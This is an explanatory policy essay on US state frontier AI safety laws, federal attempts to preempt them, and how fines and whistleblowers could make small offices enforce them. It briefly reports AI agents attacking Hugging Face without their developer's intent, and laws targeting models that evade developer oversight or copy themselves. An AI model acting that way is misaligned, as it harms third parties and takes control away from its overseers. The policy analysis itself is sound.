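The condition about strict rules matters because a company that wants one policy for all its markets will write it to satisfy the strictest market. For frontier AI, the strictest market is often the EU, which sets a lower computing threshold and allows much larger fines. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) identifies only the EU and California as jurisdictions with rules on safety frameworks, the documents in which a developer describes the dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Companies that sign the EU's code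 of practice must supply a framework to the AI Office, while California requires large developers to publish one. A developer that sells in Europe will already have written much of the material, so California's law mainly adds public access to it.

State offices look weakest on regulatory capacity. They have little experience of frontier models, and the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1m per violation, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it. New York at least funds its new office by charging large developers for the cost of administering the law. The office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, a power California did not give its agency.

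### Which duties stay inside one state

Bradford's last condition, that the market is hard to split, depends on what the law requires as much as on the product. If a developer publishes a safety framework online for Californians, anyone in the world can read it. The same is true of reports on new models and summaries of audits, and a developer would save nothing by hiding them from readers in other states.

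Work done before a model's release is nearly as hard to confine to one state, because training a second model for that state would be prohibitively expensive. A developer that has to test whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon needs to do so only once, and the result applies wherever it sells the model. The same goes for protecting the model's weights against theft.

Features that customers use are much easier to vary by location. A company can estimate where a user is from the internet connection and switch off a function there. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after the country's data protection authority objected to it, but kept it running elsewhere. In 2024 Meta released Llama models that could process images but withheld them from the EU. Many newer state laws deal with this kind of feature. Connecticut's AI law of May 2026, for instance,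 includes rules for companion chatbots, according to the National Law Review. A company could probably follow those rules in Connecticut alone, so the invented company's separate version would cost closer to 3 than to 12.

A company can comply with a rule by varying its product by location only if the rule depends on where users are. Anthropic could not do this in June 2026 because the Commerce Department's order depended on users' nationality.

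California's SB 53 requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months. The assessment may lead the company to be more careful everywhere, but only California receives the summary, and the public cannot request it under the state's records law.

So a strong rule can have a narrower effect than a weak one. If a state banned a dangerous model, the developer could switch it off there and sell it everywhere else, although selling a product that one state had judged too dangerous would be embarrassing. Requiring only a document achieves less within the state, but people outside the state get the document too.

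### What the state laws require

SB 53 applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model above the law's computing threshold. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a company that heavily modifies an older model could cross the threshold without training a new one. The full text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), separately defines "large frontier developers" as those whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500m.

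SB 53 requires every covered developer to publish a short report with each new frontier model, including details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. A large developer's report must also summarize its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, called a "frontier AI framework" in the law. It must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, and how it handles the risk of a model evading oversight inside the company.

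All three laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Much everyday harm falls outside this definition. Grok's sexualised images, for example, would not count because producing them is not one of the listed kinds of conduct.

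New York's law is the RAISE Act, and Illinois's is SB 315, now *Public Act 104-0538*. California legislators also introduced two related bills in 2025, SB 813 and AB 1405. The table describes early versions of both bills.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500m in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents; protect whistleblowers | 1 January 2026 |
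| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Much the same as California, without whistleblower rules; also file an ownership statement and help pay for the regulator | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | Much the same as California; also file an ownership statement, pay a fee and have an annual independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
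| California SB 813 (bill) | Developers that volunteer for certification | Private bodies approved by the state would certify AI models, and certified developers would get some protection in lawsuits | Not in force in 2026 |
| California AB 1405 (bill) | AI auditors | Enrol with the state and follow rules on independence and reporting | Not in force in 2026 |

The two bills would work differently from the three laws. SB 813 would offer certified developers legal protection instead of imposing a duty, so it would attract only companies that valued the protection more than the cost of certification. AB 1405 would regulate auditors. It might be more useful to Illinois than to California, because Illinois requires large developers to hire an auditor and California's SB 53 does not.

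The revenue threshold leaves a gap in all three laws. It spares small companies the paperwork, but a well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale would not count as large, however capable its models were. California's legislators did not give the attorney general power to close this gap by regulation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature would have to pass them.

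Developers may also redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction and keep the full version for five years. This is a sensible compromise for a report about dangerous abilities, but it lets the company make the first decision about what the public may read.

### How far the states copied one another

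Governor Gavin Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and in March 2026 she signed a version that repeats many of California's definitions nearly word for word. It also repeats California's legislative finding that the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily but not all of them disclose enough.

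New York gave up a good deal to match California. Cooley lists the changes:

- The original act prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amended act has no such ban.
- It required an annual independent audit, which also went.
- It covered models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a larger one. The amended act covers them only if they pass the computing threshold themselves.
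- It protected employees who reported safety concerns. California's law does this too, but New York removed its version anyway.
- Its maximum fines were ten times higher.

The amendments also require developers in New York to publish a report with each new model and provide regular summaries of internal risk assessments, and they set the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 casualties instead of 100. But they removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases, which was the only duty that applied to the model itself. Most of the remaining duties apply to documents about the model. Legislators wanted the two laws to match, so they weakened the stricter one, whereas Vogel described strict rules causing weaker ones to be tightened.

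Supporters of California's law weakened it before it passed. To address opposition, they dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100m to $500m, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

Illinois then kept the shared definitions and thresholds but restored the annual audit that both other states had dropped. The bill had nearly unanimous support, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). All three states let developers follow an equivalent federal standard in place of at least some state duties, but Illinois will accept one only if it requires comparable audits.

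Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have effectively created a national compliance standard, since developers will operate their models in those states and nationwide. This prediction is reasonable and fits the invented case of three states with one rule, but it can't yet be checked against what companies do, because only California's version is in force.

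Where the laws differ, a developer with a single framework will probably write it to satisfy the strictest wording. California and Illinois ask a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York asks it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. If New York's office holds companies to this wording, frameworks could become more informative for everybody from January 2027. An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also called for machine-readable risk summaries, which would make it easier for outsiders to compare companies.

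Developers have mostly welcomed the copying. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the RAISE Act and liked having similar laws in two large state economies. Vogel's account predicts this, because a company that already meets California's rule has little more to do to meet the same rule in New York, and its competitors have to meet it too. But companies also tend to support laws that require little of them, so their approval is not evidence that the laws are demanding.

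### What developers have published since January 2026

Safety frameworks existed well before any state required them, so any effect of SB 53 has to go beyond what companies were already doing. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to produce one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how several developers revised their frameworks in 2025 to cover harmful manipulation, misaligned models and models that copy themselves.

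On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with California's AI safety law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, the four kinds of weapon named in the law, sabotage by AI and loss of control. It also explains how the company rates its models' abilities, protects their weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic acknowledged that much of this reflected "an evolution of practices we've followed for years", going back to its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023.

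The evidence for other companies is weaker. TensorFeed, a little-known website, lists a Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI reportedly published in May 2026. If so, OpenAI now has one document for regulators and another, its Preparedness Framework, for its voluntary policy. But no stronger source supports the date, and a new document would not show that OpenAI had changed its practices.

The reports that accompany new models have probably changed even less. A developer can comply with SB 53 by putting the required information in a system card, and the leading companies were already publishing these. The law requires large developers to summarise the role of outside evaluators, and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes the work of UK AISI and Apollo Research. However, OpenAI had already been describing outside testing in its system cards since GPT-4 in 2023, though the law may have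 made such disclosures harder to omit.

By the standard for real effect, SB 53 has clearly produced published output, but nobody has publicly traced a delayed release, a new safeguard or a cancelled model to it. The lack of such cases counts against the strongest claims for the law, but it is weak evidence against any effect, because the law is less than a year old and a company that quietly became more careful would have little reason to credit it.

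The better case for SB 53 is that it makes existing promises harder to break. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own safety framework risked only bad publicity. It can now face a civil penalty, and if it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic argues that the law stops companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensifies. A developer can still weaken its framework openly, as long as it explains why, because the law sets no minimum level of safety.

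Another limit is that Anthropic has a legal duty to follow only one of its two documents, the framework it publishes under the law. The company says the other, its Responsible Scaling Policy, will remain voluntary and may go beyond what regulators require, so it can make more ambitious promises there without being legally bound to keep them. The ban on misleading statements applies to both documents.

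This arrangement also gives companies a reason to promise less. A careful lawyer will prefer a commitment to "appropriate testing" over a commitment to a precise test before every release, because the vaguer one is almost impossible to break. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that frameworks differ in how they define dangerous levels of ability, how often they require tests, and whether they include measures as drastic as deleting a model's weights. SB 53 allows all this variation. New York's demand for detail should make vague commitments harder to defend, and the Illinois auditors may discourage them more, since they are difficult to audit.

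The most promising new duty covers what companies do with their models before release. A large developer must now have a process for assessing the catastrophic risks of internal use and must send the results to the state. Earlier public attention focused on products, but much of the trouble in 2026 came from models that developers were training or testing. The duty may well have led developers to examine their own systems more closely, but OpenAI attributed its stricter controls that summer to the Hugging Face attack. California's Office of Emergency Services may know whether the law played a part there or elsewhere, but the summaries it receives are confidential.

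## Conflicting rules and the attempt to override state law

The three states with frontier AI laws have copied one another closely, but the next state does not have to. The White House and much of the technology industry want federal law to displace state AI laws, which is called preemption. They complain that companies cannot work under fifty different sets of rules. Whether they are right depends on how the rules differ, because some differences cost a company very little and others make it impossible to comply with every state's law.

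### Rules that differ, contradict or leave gaps

Two rules can differ and still be easy to follow together. Illinois will require large developers to have an annual independent audit and California does not, so a developer that hires an auditor complies in both states. The developer pays to meet the strictest version of each duty, and pays lawyers to work out which version that is.

Contradictory rules are a bigger problem, because a company that obeys one breaks the other. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an example from Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA): some online safety laws require services to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect or keep to do it. A service may still be able to check a user's age and then delete the evidence,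 so whether the rules truly contradict each other depends on their exact wording.

Texas and Colorado came closer to having conflicting rules. Texas bans AI developed with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone do not prove intent, according to Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order*. Colorado's original AI Act would have made developers guard against unequal results regardless of intent. The US Justice Department argued that in hiring, where one applicant's gain is another's loss, a developer can even out the results only by deliberately favouring some groups. If that is correct, obeying Colorado's law could have meant breaking Texas's. Colorado replaced its act before it took effect, so no company had to comply with both.

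Demands from different countries can also conflict. If British law had required UK AISI's tests before a model could be sold, OpenAI and Anthropic could have met the White House's September 2026 request to hold models back only by staying out of the British market.

Gaps let a company move to wherever the rules are weakest. A developer could, for instance, give its riskiest internal work to an office outside California, where employees might lack the whistleblower protection in California's law. No developer is publicly known to have chosen an office for this reason.

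Most differences among the frontier laws passed so far are compatible, and direct contradictions are hard to find. Even the compatible differences had mostly not taken effect by late 2026, when only California's law was in force. Gaps are widespread because most states have no frontier law.

Very few state AI laws put duties on frontier developers, but industry figures make the patchwork look much larger because they cover AI laws on every subject. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

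### The case for one national rule

In its legislative framework of 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Schruers describes the aim slightly differently. He says that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that what matters is whether the country has a harmonised approach. He worries that states will define AI products in different ways, that small businesses will bear the heaviest costs, and that some services will withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult.

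The argument about small businesses is reasonable for AI law in general, but it is weak against the frontier laws, which place most of their duties on large developers. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model does not have to write a safety framework.

Another argument is that one state should not govern the rest. xAI made this argument in court against Colorado, objecting that the state's act would apply to any AI system that affected a single Colorado resident, wherever the company built or ran it. The argument is also democratic, because people in Texas cannot vote out Colorado's legislators. The legal argument has been weaker since 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California law on how farmers house pigs, even though nearly all the pork sold there came from other states.

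The national security argument for preemption starts from competition with other countries. President Trump's order on state AI laws says that American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" (quoted in the National Law Review, 2026). Supporters could make a better argument from secrecy. The federal government now classifies its tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, so a state office may have to judge a developer's risk summary without knowing what the National Security Agency found. This is a good reason to give federal officials the final say on the gravest risks, but not to stop a state from asking a company to publish its safety plan.

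### What compliance costs

The most common argument for a single rule is that it would lower compliance costs, but this argument has the least evidence. The most prominent figure comes from CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, who estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600bn through 2035. About $561bn of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity, and CCIA represents companies that want preemption.

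Even if the estimate is right, it does not measure what companies spend to comply with state laws. No one, including opponents of preemption, appears to have published a measurement of what SB 53 has cost any developer. The companies have the figures and could publish them.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer with $500m in revenue, just large enough to face the full set of duties, employs ten people at $300,000 each to comply with California's law. That costs $3m a year, or 0.6% of revenue. If New York's law is nearly the same, the developer might need two more people to comply with it, costing another 0.12%. The extra cost of each additional state matters most in the argument about fragmentation, because a national rule as strict as California's would still require the first ten people. Both percentages would be far smaller for the largest developers.

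The cost could rise quickly if states stopped copying one another, for instance if five states each required a separate audit against a different standard. The industry's fear is therefore reasonable as a forecast, though it is much less convincing when applied to the frontier laws passed so far.

### The case for many

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, calls the states "laboratories of democracy" that can try different approaches and give Congress examples to work from. The history of audit requirements supports him. California and New York dropped them, Illinois restored them, and two months later a bipartisan bill in Congress included an annual independent audit. Its drafters may have reached the idea independently, but they named the Illinois law as one their bill was meant to displace, so they knew about it.

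A second authority also helps when the first one fails. In June 2026, the White House stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments without anyone else's agreement, but it could not stop California from requiring developers to publish their safety frameworks. This protection is only partial, because a state office with no testers cannot replace a federal testing centre.

The most practical argument against overriding state law is that Congress has not acted. At a debate on 1 December 2026, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year. Schruers expected some action but doubted it would be comprehensive. If Congress blocked state laws without imposing duties of its own, there would be no binding rules for some time.

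State action also has some conservative supporters. David Dunmoyer of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group, told Roll Call that Texans were disappointed by Trump's order and that there was a sense of "states being punished" for taking the lead. Butler accepts that a federal law could bring consistency, but he wants Congress to find the strongest protections any state has passed and match them nationally.

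### Executive Order 14365 and the Utah bill

Congress first tried to preempt state AI laws through a 2025 budget bill that contained a ten-year moratorium on them. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. Republicans looked for another way to pass similar language that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, but they failed again.

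President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order required the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws in court. It also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States with such laws would lose access to part of a $42.5bn federal broadband programme, though they could keep some federal grants by agreeing not to enforce the laws while the grants lasted.

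An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Butler wrote that the president "does not have the authority" to eliminate state laws. Federal law displaces state law when Congress says so, when Congress has taken over a whole field of regulation, or when the two conflict, either because a company cannot obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress intended. A president who wants to remove a state law without Congress has to persuade a court or the state. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told Roll Call that the government has limited power to change the conditions on grants that Congress created.

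The White House tried persuasion in Utah. Fiefia's bill, HB 286, would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state, and would have let whistleblowers sue. It would also have required child protection plans for popular chatbots. On 12 February 2026 a White House office wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Roll Call reported that the one-page memo gave no legal reasons.

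The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it. Both accounts can be true, since sponsors often withdraw bills that have no chance. The letter probably mattered, because it came from the legislators' own party and went directly to the chamber's leader. But many bills fail in short state sessions, and no Utah senator appears to have said publicly that the letter changed their vote.

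Fiefia still beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary in June, by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

The order had less influence where Democrats were in charge. New York finished amending its RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois passed SB 315 in May. On 7 May, CCIA asked Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. The order was still in effect in early December, but no court had endorsed the theory behind it.

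### How Colorado's law changed before a court ruled

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered "high-risk" systems rather than frontier models as such. High-risk systems were those that play a substantial part in decisions about things like jobs, education and health care. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and disclose how they did so. Organisations using the systems had to assess their effects every year. The act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026.

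On 9 April xAI sued to block Colorado's act. The company argued that the act would violate its freedom of speech by forcing it to retrain its Grok model to express the state's views on fairness. It also said that the act burdened commerce between states, used vague terms, and broke the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by exempting systems meant to increase diversity.

The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April and, according to the National Law Review, relied only on equal protection. It did not claim that any federal AI law displaced Colorado's, presumably because there was none. Its equal protection argument would be of little use against California's SB 53, which does not address discrimination.

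Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the act on 14 May, 35 days after xAI sued and 20 days after the Justice Department joined. The new law relies mainly on telling people that a company is using AI. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). No court had ruled on either complaint, and a ruling on the old act is now unlikely because most of what they challenged is gone.

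The law was in trouble long before the lawsuits, although the timing suggests that they worked. Polis had signed the original with reservations in 2024. The legislature delayed it in August 2025, months before Trump's order, and a working group was already negotiating changes when the order came out. Loren Furman, who represented business in those talks as head of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, told Roll Call early in 2026 that she hadn't seen "a lot of attention paid" to the order. The legislative calendar could also explain the May date, because Colorado's session normally ends in the first half of that month, and that was the last convenient chance to change a law due to start in June.

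Furman's account does not settle the matter, because she spoke before the lawsuits and business groups wanted a weaker law. The suits may well have helped those who wanted to remove duties rather than clarify them. Fear of litigation is a less likely explanation, since Furman expected the state's attorney general to fight any federal challenge and said he was suing the administration almost daily.

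Colorado probably rewrote the law because it was flawed and local businesses opposed it, and the federal threat may partly explain how much the state gave up. Settling this would require the working group's drafts from before and after 9 April, which would show whether the testing duties were dropped before the lawsuits or because of them.

The episode is a warning for other states either way, because the federal government did not have to win its argument in court, or even make it there. A state law is most vulnerable between its passage and its start date, when companies know what it will cost them and nobody has yet benefited from it. The Illinois audits, which begin in 2028, will be at that stage for more than a year.

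### The FTC's theory of deception

Order 14365 also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, to explain when that ban overrides state AI laws. The FTC had 90 days, as Moriarty (2026) notes in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. It took 202 days, voting 2–0 on 1 July to publish a proposed policy statement.

The FTC argues in its proposal that people expect an AI system to give the most accurate answer it can, so a company that secretly steers the answers towards another goal is deceiving its customers. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains that this may be deceptive even when a state law requires the steering. On this theory, a developer in Colorado would have to break either state or federal law. In its announcement (2026), the FTC said that such a state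 law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

There are good reasons to doubt this. The contradiction exists only if the company hides what it is doing. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026) describes the policy's target as "undisclosed objectives", so a company could apparently obey both laws by telling users that it adjusts its model to prevent discrimination. TechFreedom, a think tank, had pointed out in March that the FTC Act does not expressly preempt any state law. According to its *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026), courts have long let states regulate deceptive practices unless state and federal rules cannot coexist.

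EFF (2026), a digital rights group commenting jointly with others, said the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC judge which AI answers are accurate enough. It added that the vague wording would let officials put informal pressure on developers. EPIC (2026) said the FTC had not shown how obeying a state law deceives anyone.

The statement was still a proposal in late November. A final version would be guidance without the force of a regulation, and the duty that inspired it is mostly gone. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reads the statement as also aimed at Colorado's revised act, but that act is based on notices, so it seems a poor example of hidden steering. The theory would also be hard to apply to the frontier laws, because they require developers to publish documents and don't regulate the models' answers.

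### The June draft and the FRONTIER Act

Only Congress can settle the matter properly. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would impose federal duties on frontier developers and, for three years, preempt state laws on AI model development.

Reporters disagreed about how much state law the House draft bill would override. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) said it would override some state laws, while Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said it would not override Illinois's SB 315. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned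 that the industry would use the clause in court to get state measures struck down.

The sponsors returned on 23 July with a shorter bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). It sets no time limit on preemption, but it bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office says the clause targets laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois.

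| State rule | Example | Under the July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework or risk report | California, New York, Illinois | States could not require it |
| Have an independent audit | Illinois | States could not require it |
| Report safety incidents to the state | California, New York, Illinois | States could not require it |
| Protect whistleblowers | California | Not one of the three subjects, so probably survives |
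| Protect children who use chatbots | Utah's HB 286 | Survives |
| Ban the release of an unreasonably risky model | New York's original act | Not one of the three subjects, so possibly survives |

The last row is odd because the bill, read literally, would stop a state from demanding a document about a dangerous model but might let it ban the model. Courts would probably have to decide whether such a ban interfered with the federal scheme. They might also have to decide whether "new" covers only duties that states add later. It may include existing duties, since the bill forbids states to "enforce" as well as adopt such rules, and the summary names existing laws.

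In exchange, the bill would create stronger federal duties than any state has passed. Every large developer would have to publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements and undergo an annual audit. The very largest would also have to retain a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their precautions were adequate. If that organisation found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

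A first suspension could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, renewable if the secretary made a new finding. Breaking an order could cost a developer $10m per violation for each day it continued. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through this process. The administration could no longer improvise on that ground, as it did in several of its dealings with developers in 2026.

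States would keep a role in enforcement. A state attorney general could opt in to receive the reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules, but the state's case would have to wait if the US attorney general then sued over the same violations. This arrangement may suit a small office well, since it could use federal paperwork and penalties without writing its own rules.

The bill would partly close the gap for laboratories that spend heavily but earn little. It classes a frontier developer as large once its revenue passes $50m over three years and its spending on AI development reaches $1bn, whereas the states' threshold is more than $500m of revenue in one year. The bill would also open a new gap, because its ban on state incident reporting covers anyone who builds or owns an AI model, while the federal duty to report covers only frontier developers. A state could not impose a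 new duty to report safety failures on the maker of a smaller model, and the bill would not require that company to report them to the federal government either.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the preemption clause and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and no action since the bill went to committee the day it was introduced.

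### A federal floor

The midterm elections of November 2026 changed the negotiations. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version that would narrow the preemption clause so that it overrides only state laws less protective than the federal one. By the end of the month she had not published the full text, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

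A federal floor would preserve most of what the states have gained and cover states with no law. It would help companies less, because they would still have to monitor fifty legislatures in case one went further. That burden might be tolerable, since developers can usually satisfy compatible rules by following the strictest. Courts could still strike down state rules that made it impossible to comply with federal law. Butler favours combining a federal floor with this limit on conflicting state rules.

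Deciding which laws are "more protective" would sometimes be difficult. A rule requiring incident reports within three days is plainly stricter than one allowing fifteen. But a state might require developers to publish details of their safeguards that federal law lets them redact for security, which would inform attackers as well as citizens. A developer that disliked the state rule could argue in court that it was less protective than the federal one, and the state would have to pay to defend it.

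The new version also needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House, 31 more than the Democrats have, and 67 in the Senate, 11 more than they have. The White House has wanted preemption with few duties attached, and Axios reported in June that it was sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies. Trahan now offers stricter duties with much less preemption, so the two sides' positions are probably further apart than before.

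The July bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's take effect on 1 January, before the new Congress meets.

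## Enforcing the law with few staff

Even if Congress leaves the state laws alone, companies will change their conduct only if they expect someone to enforce those laws. The offices that enforce AI laws have few people who understand frontier models. In November 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was planning to hire one AI expert and some "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). The EU AI Office was adding 38 people as its enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. Offices of this size can still deter a large company if the penalty is high and violations are reasonably likely to be discovered.

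### When a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic reasoning in 1968. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

p × F > G

where G is what the company would gain by breaking the rule, F is the fine, and p is the chance that it ends up paying.

Suppose a developer with $20bn in yearly revenue could save $5m by skipping a test it promised in its safety framework. California's maximum fine under SB 53 is $1m per violation, so the company would come out $4m ahead even if it were certain to be caught. Better detection alone therefore can't make this fine a sufficient deterrent. The EU's AI Act allows a fine of 3% of worldwide revenue, which is $600m for this company. That would be sufficient if the chance of being fined exceeded 5/600, or about 0.8%.

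The AI Act bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, and violations carry its highest fines, up to 7% of revenue. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

| Fine on a company with $20bn in revenue | p needed to deter a $5m gain | p needed to deter a $100m gain |
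|---|---|---|
| $1m (SB 53 maximum) | Never enough | Never enough |
| $30m (a twentieth of the EU's 3% maximum) | 17% | Never enough |
| $600m (EU maximum of 3%) | 0.8% | 17% |
| $1.4bn (EU maximum of 7%) | 0.4% | 7% |

The 0.8% figure probably makes the EU law look stronger than it is. Regulators seldom impose the maximum fine, and a $30m fine would need a 17% chance of being paid to offset a $5m gain. The company could also gain far more than that if skipping the test let it launch ahead of a rival.

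The chance of paying is also lower than the chance of getting caught. Someone has to notice the violation, the office has to prove it, and the fine has to survive an appeal. If each step has a one-in-five chance, p is 0.8%, and even the $600m fine falls just short.

### Losses other than the fine

A company that gets caught may also lose customers, face private lawsuits or struggle to hire. If these losses come to R, the condition becomes p × (F + R) > G. With a 10% chance of getting caught and a fine of $1m, R would have to exceed $49m, about 0.25% of the company's revenue. A few cancelled contracts with banks or hospitals could cost that much. But customers will leave only if they care about the violation, and few would care about a late document.

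A court can also make the company give up its profit from the violation. The company then loses F + G if caught, and California's $1m fine is enough if p exceeds five-sixths (about 83%), which is very high but possible.

The total fine depends on how a court counts violations, so an older law with small fines per violation can lead to larger fines for a developer than a new law written for frontier AI. Six broken promises under SB 53 could cost a company $6m. Florida's consumer protection law allows only $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026), but the maximum would be $1bn if a court counted each of 100,000 misled customers separately.

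Companies also fear that a scandal will lead to stricter laws. This fear is a limited deterrent, because stricter laws would burden the whole industry, while the company that broke the rule would keep what it gained.

The formula is also weak because it assumes the company made a choice. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody at OpenAI had intended the attack, so nobody had weighed a fine against a gain. A penalty can still help in such cases by giving managers a reason to pay for monitoring, but only if they realise beforehand that they might need it.

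### Cheap ways to catch more violations

A small office can raise p without hiring many investigators if other people find most of the violations, and employees are best placed to do so. Suppose 50 employees know about the skipped test and each has a 2% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 64%. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 0.2%, the chance of at least one report drops to about 10%.

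SB 53 protects "certain employees" of frontier developers when they report dangers, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*. These are mainly employees who manage the gravest risks, so an engineer on another team would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The EU AI Office has an online inbox where insiders can report a violation in any EU language and answer follow-up questions without giving their names, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Insider reports are especially important because ordinary citizens can't use the Office's separate complaints form to report a breach of the duties on general-purpose models.

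Anonymity protects employees less when only a few people know the secret, because the company can guess who talked. The employees in the example also have the same managers and colleagues, and often own a lot of company stock, so they may well all stay silent. A tip is also of little use to an office where nobody can judge it.

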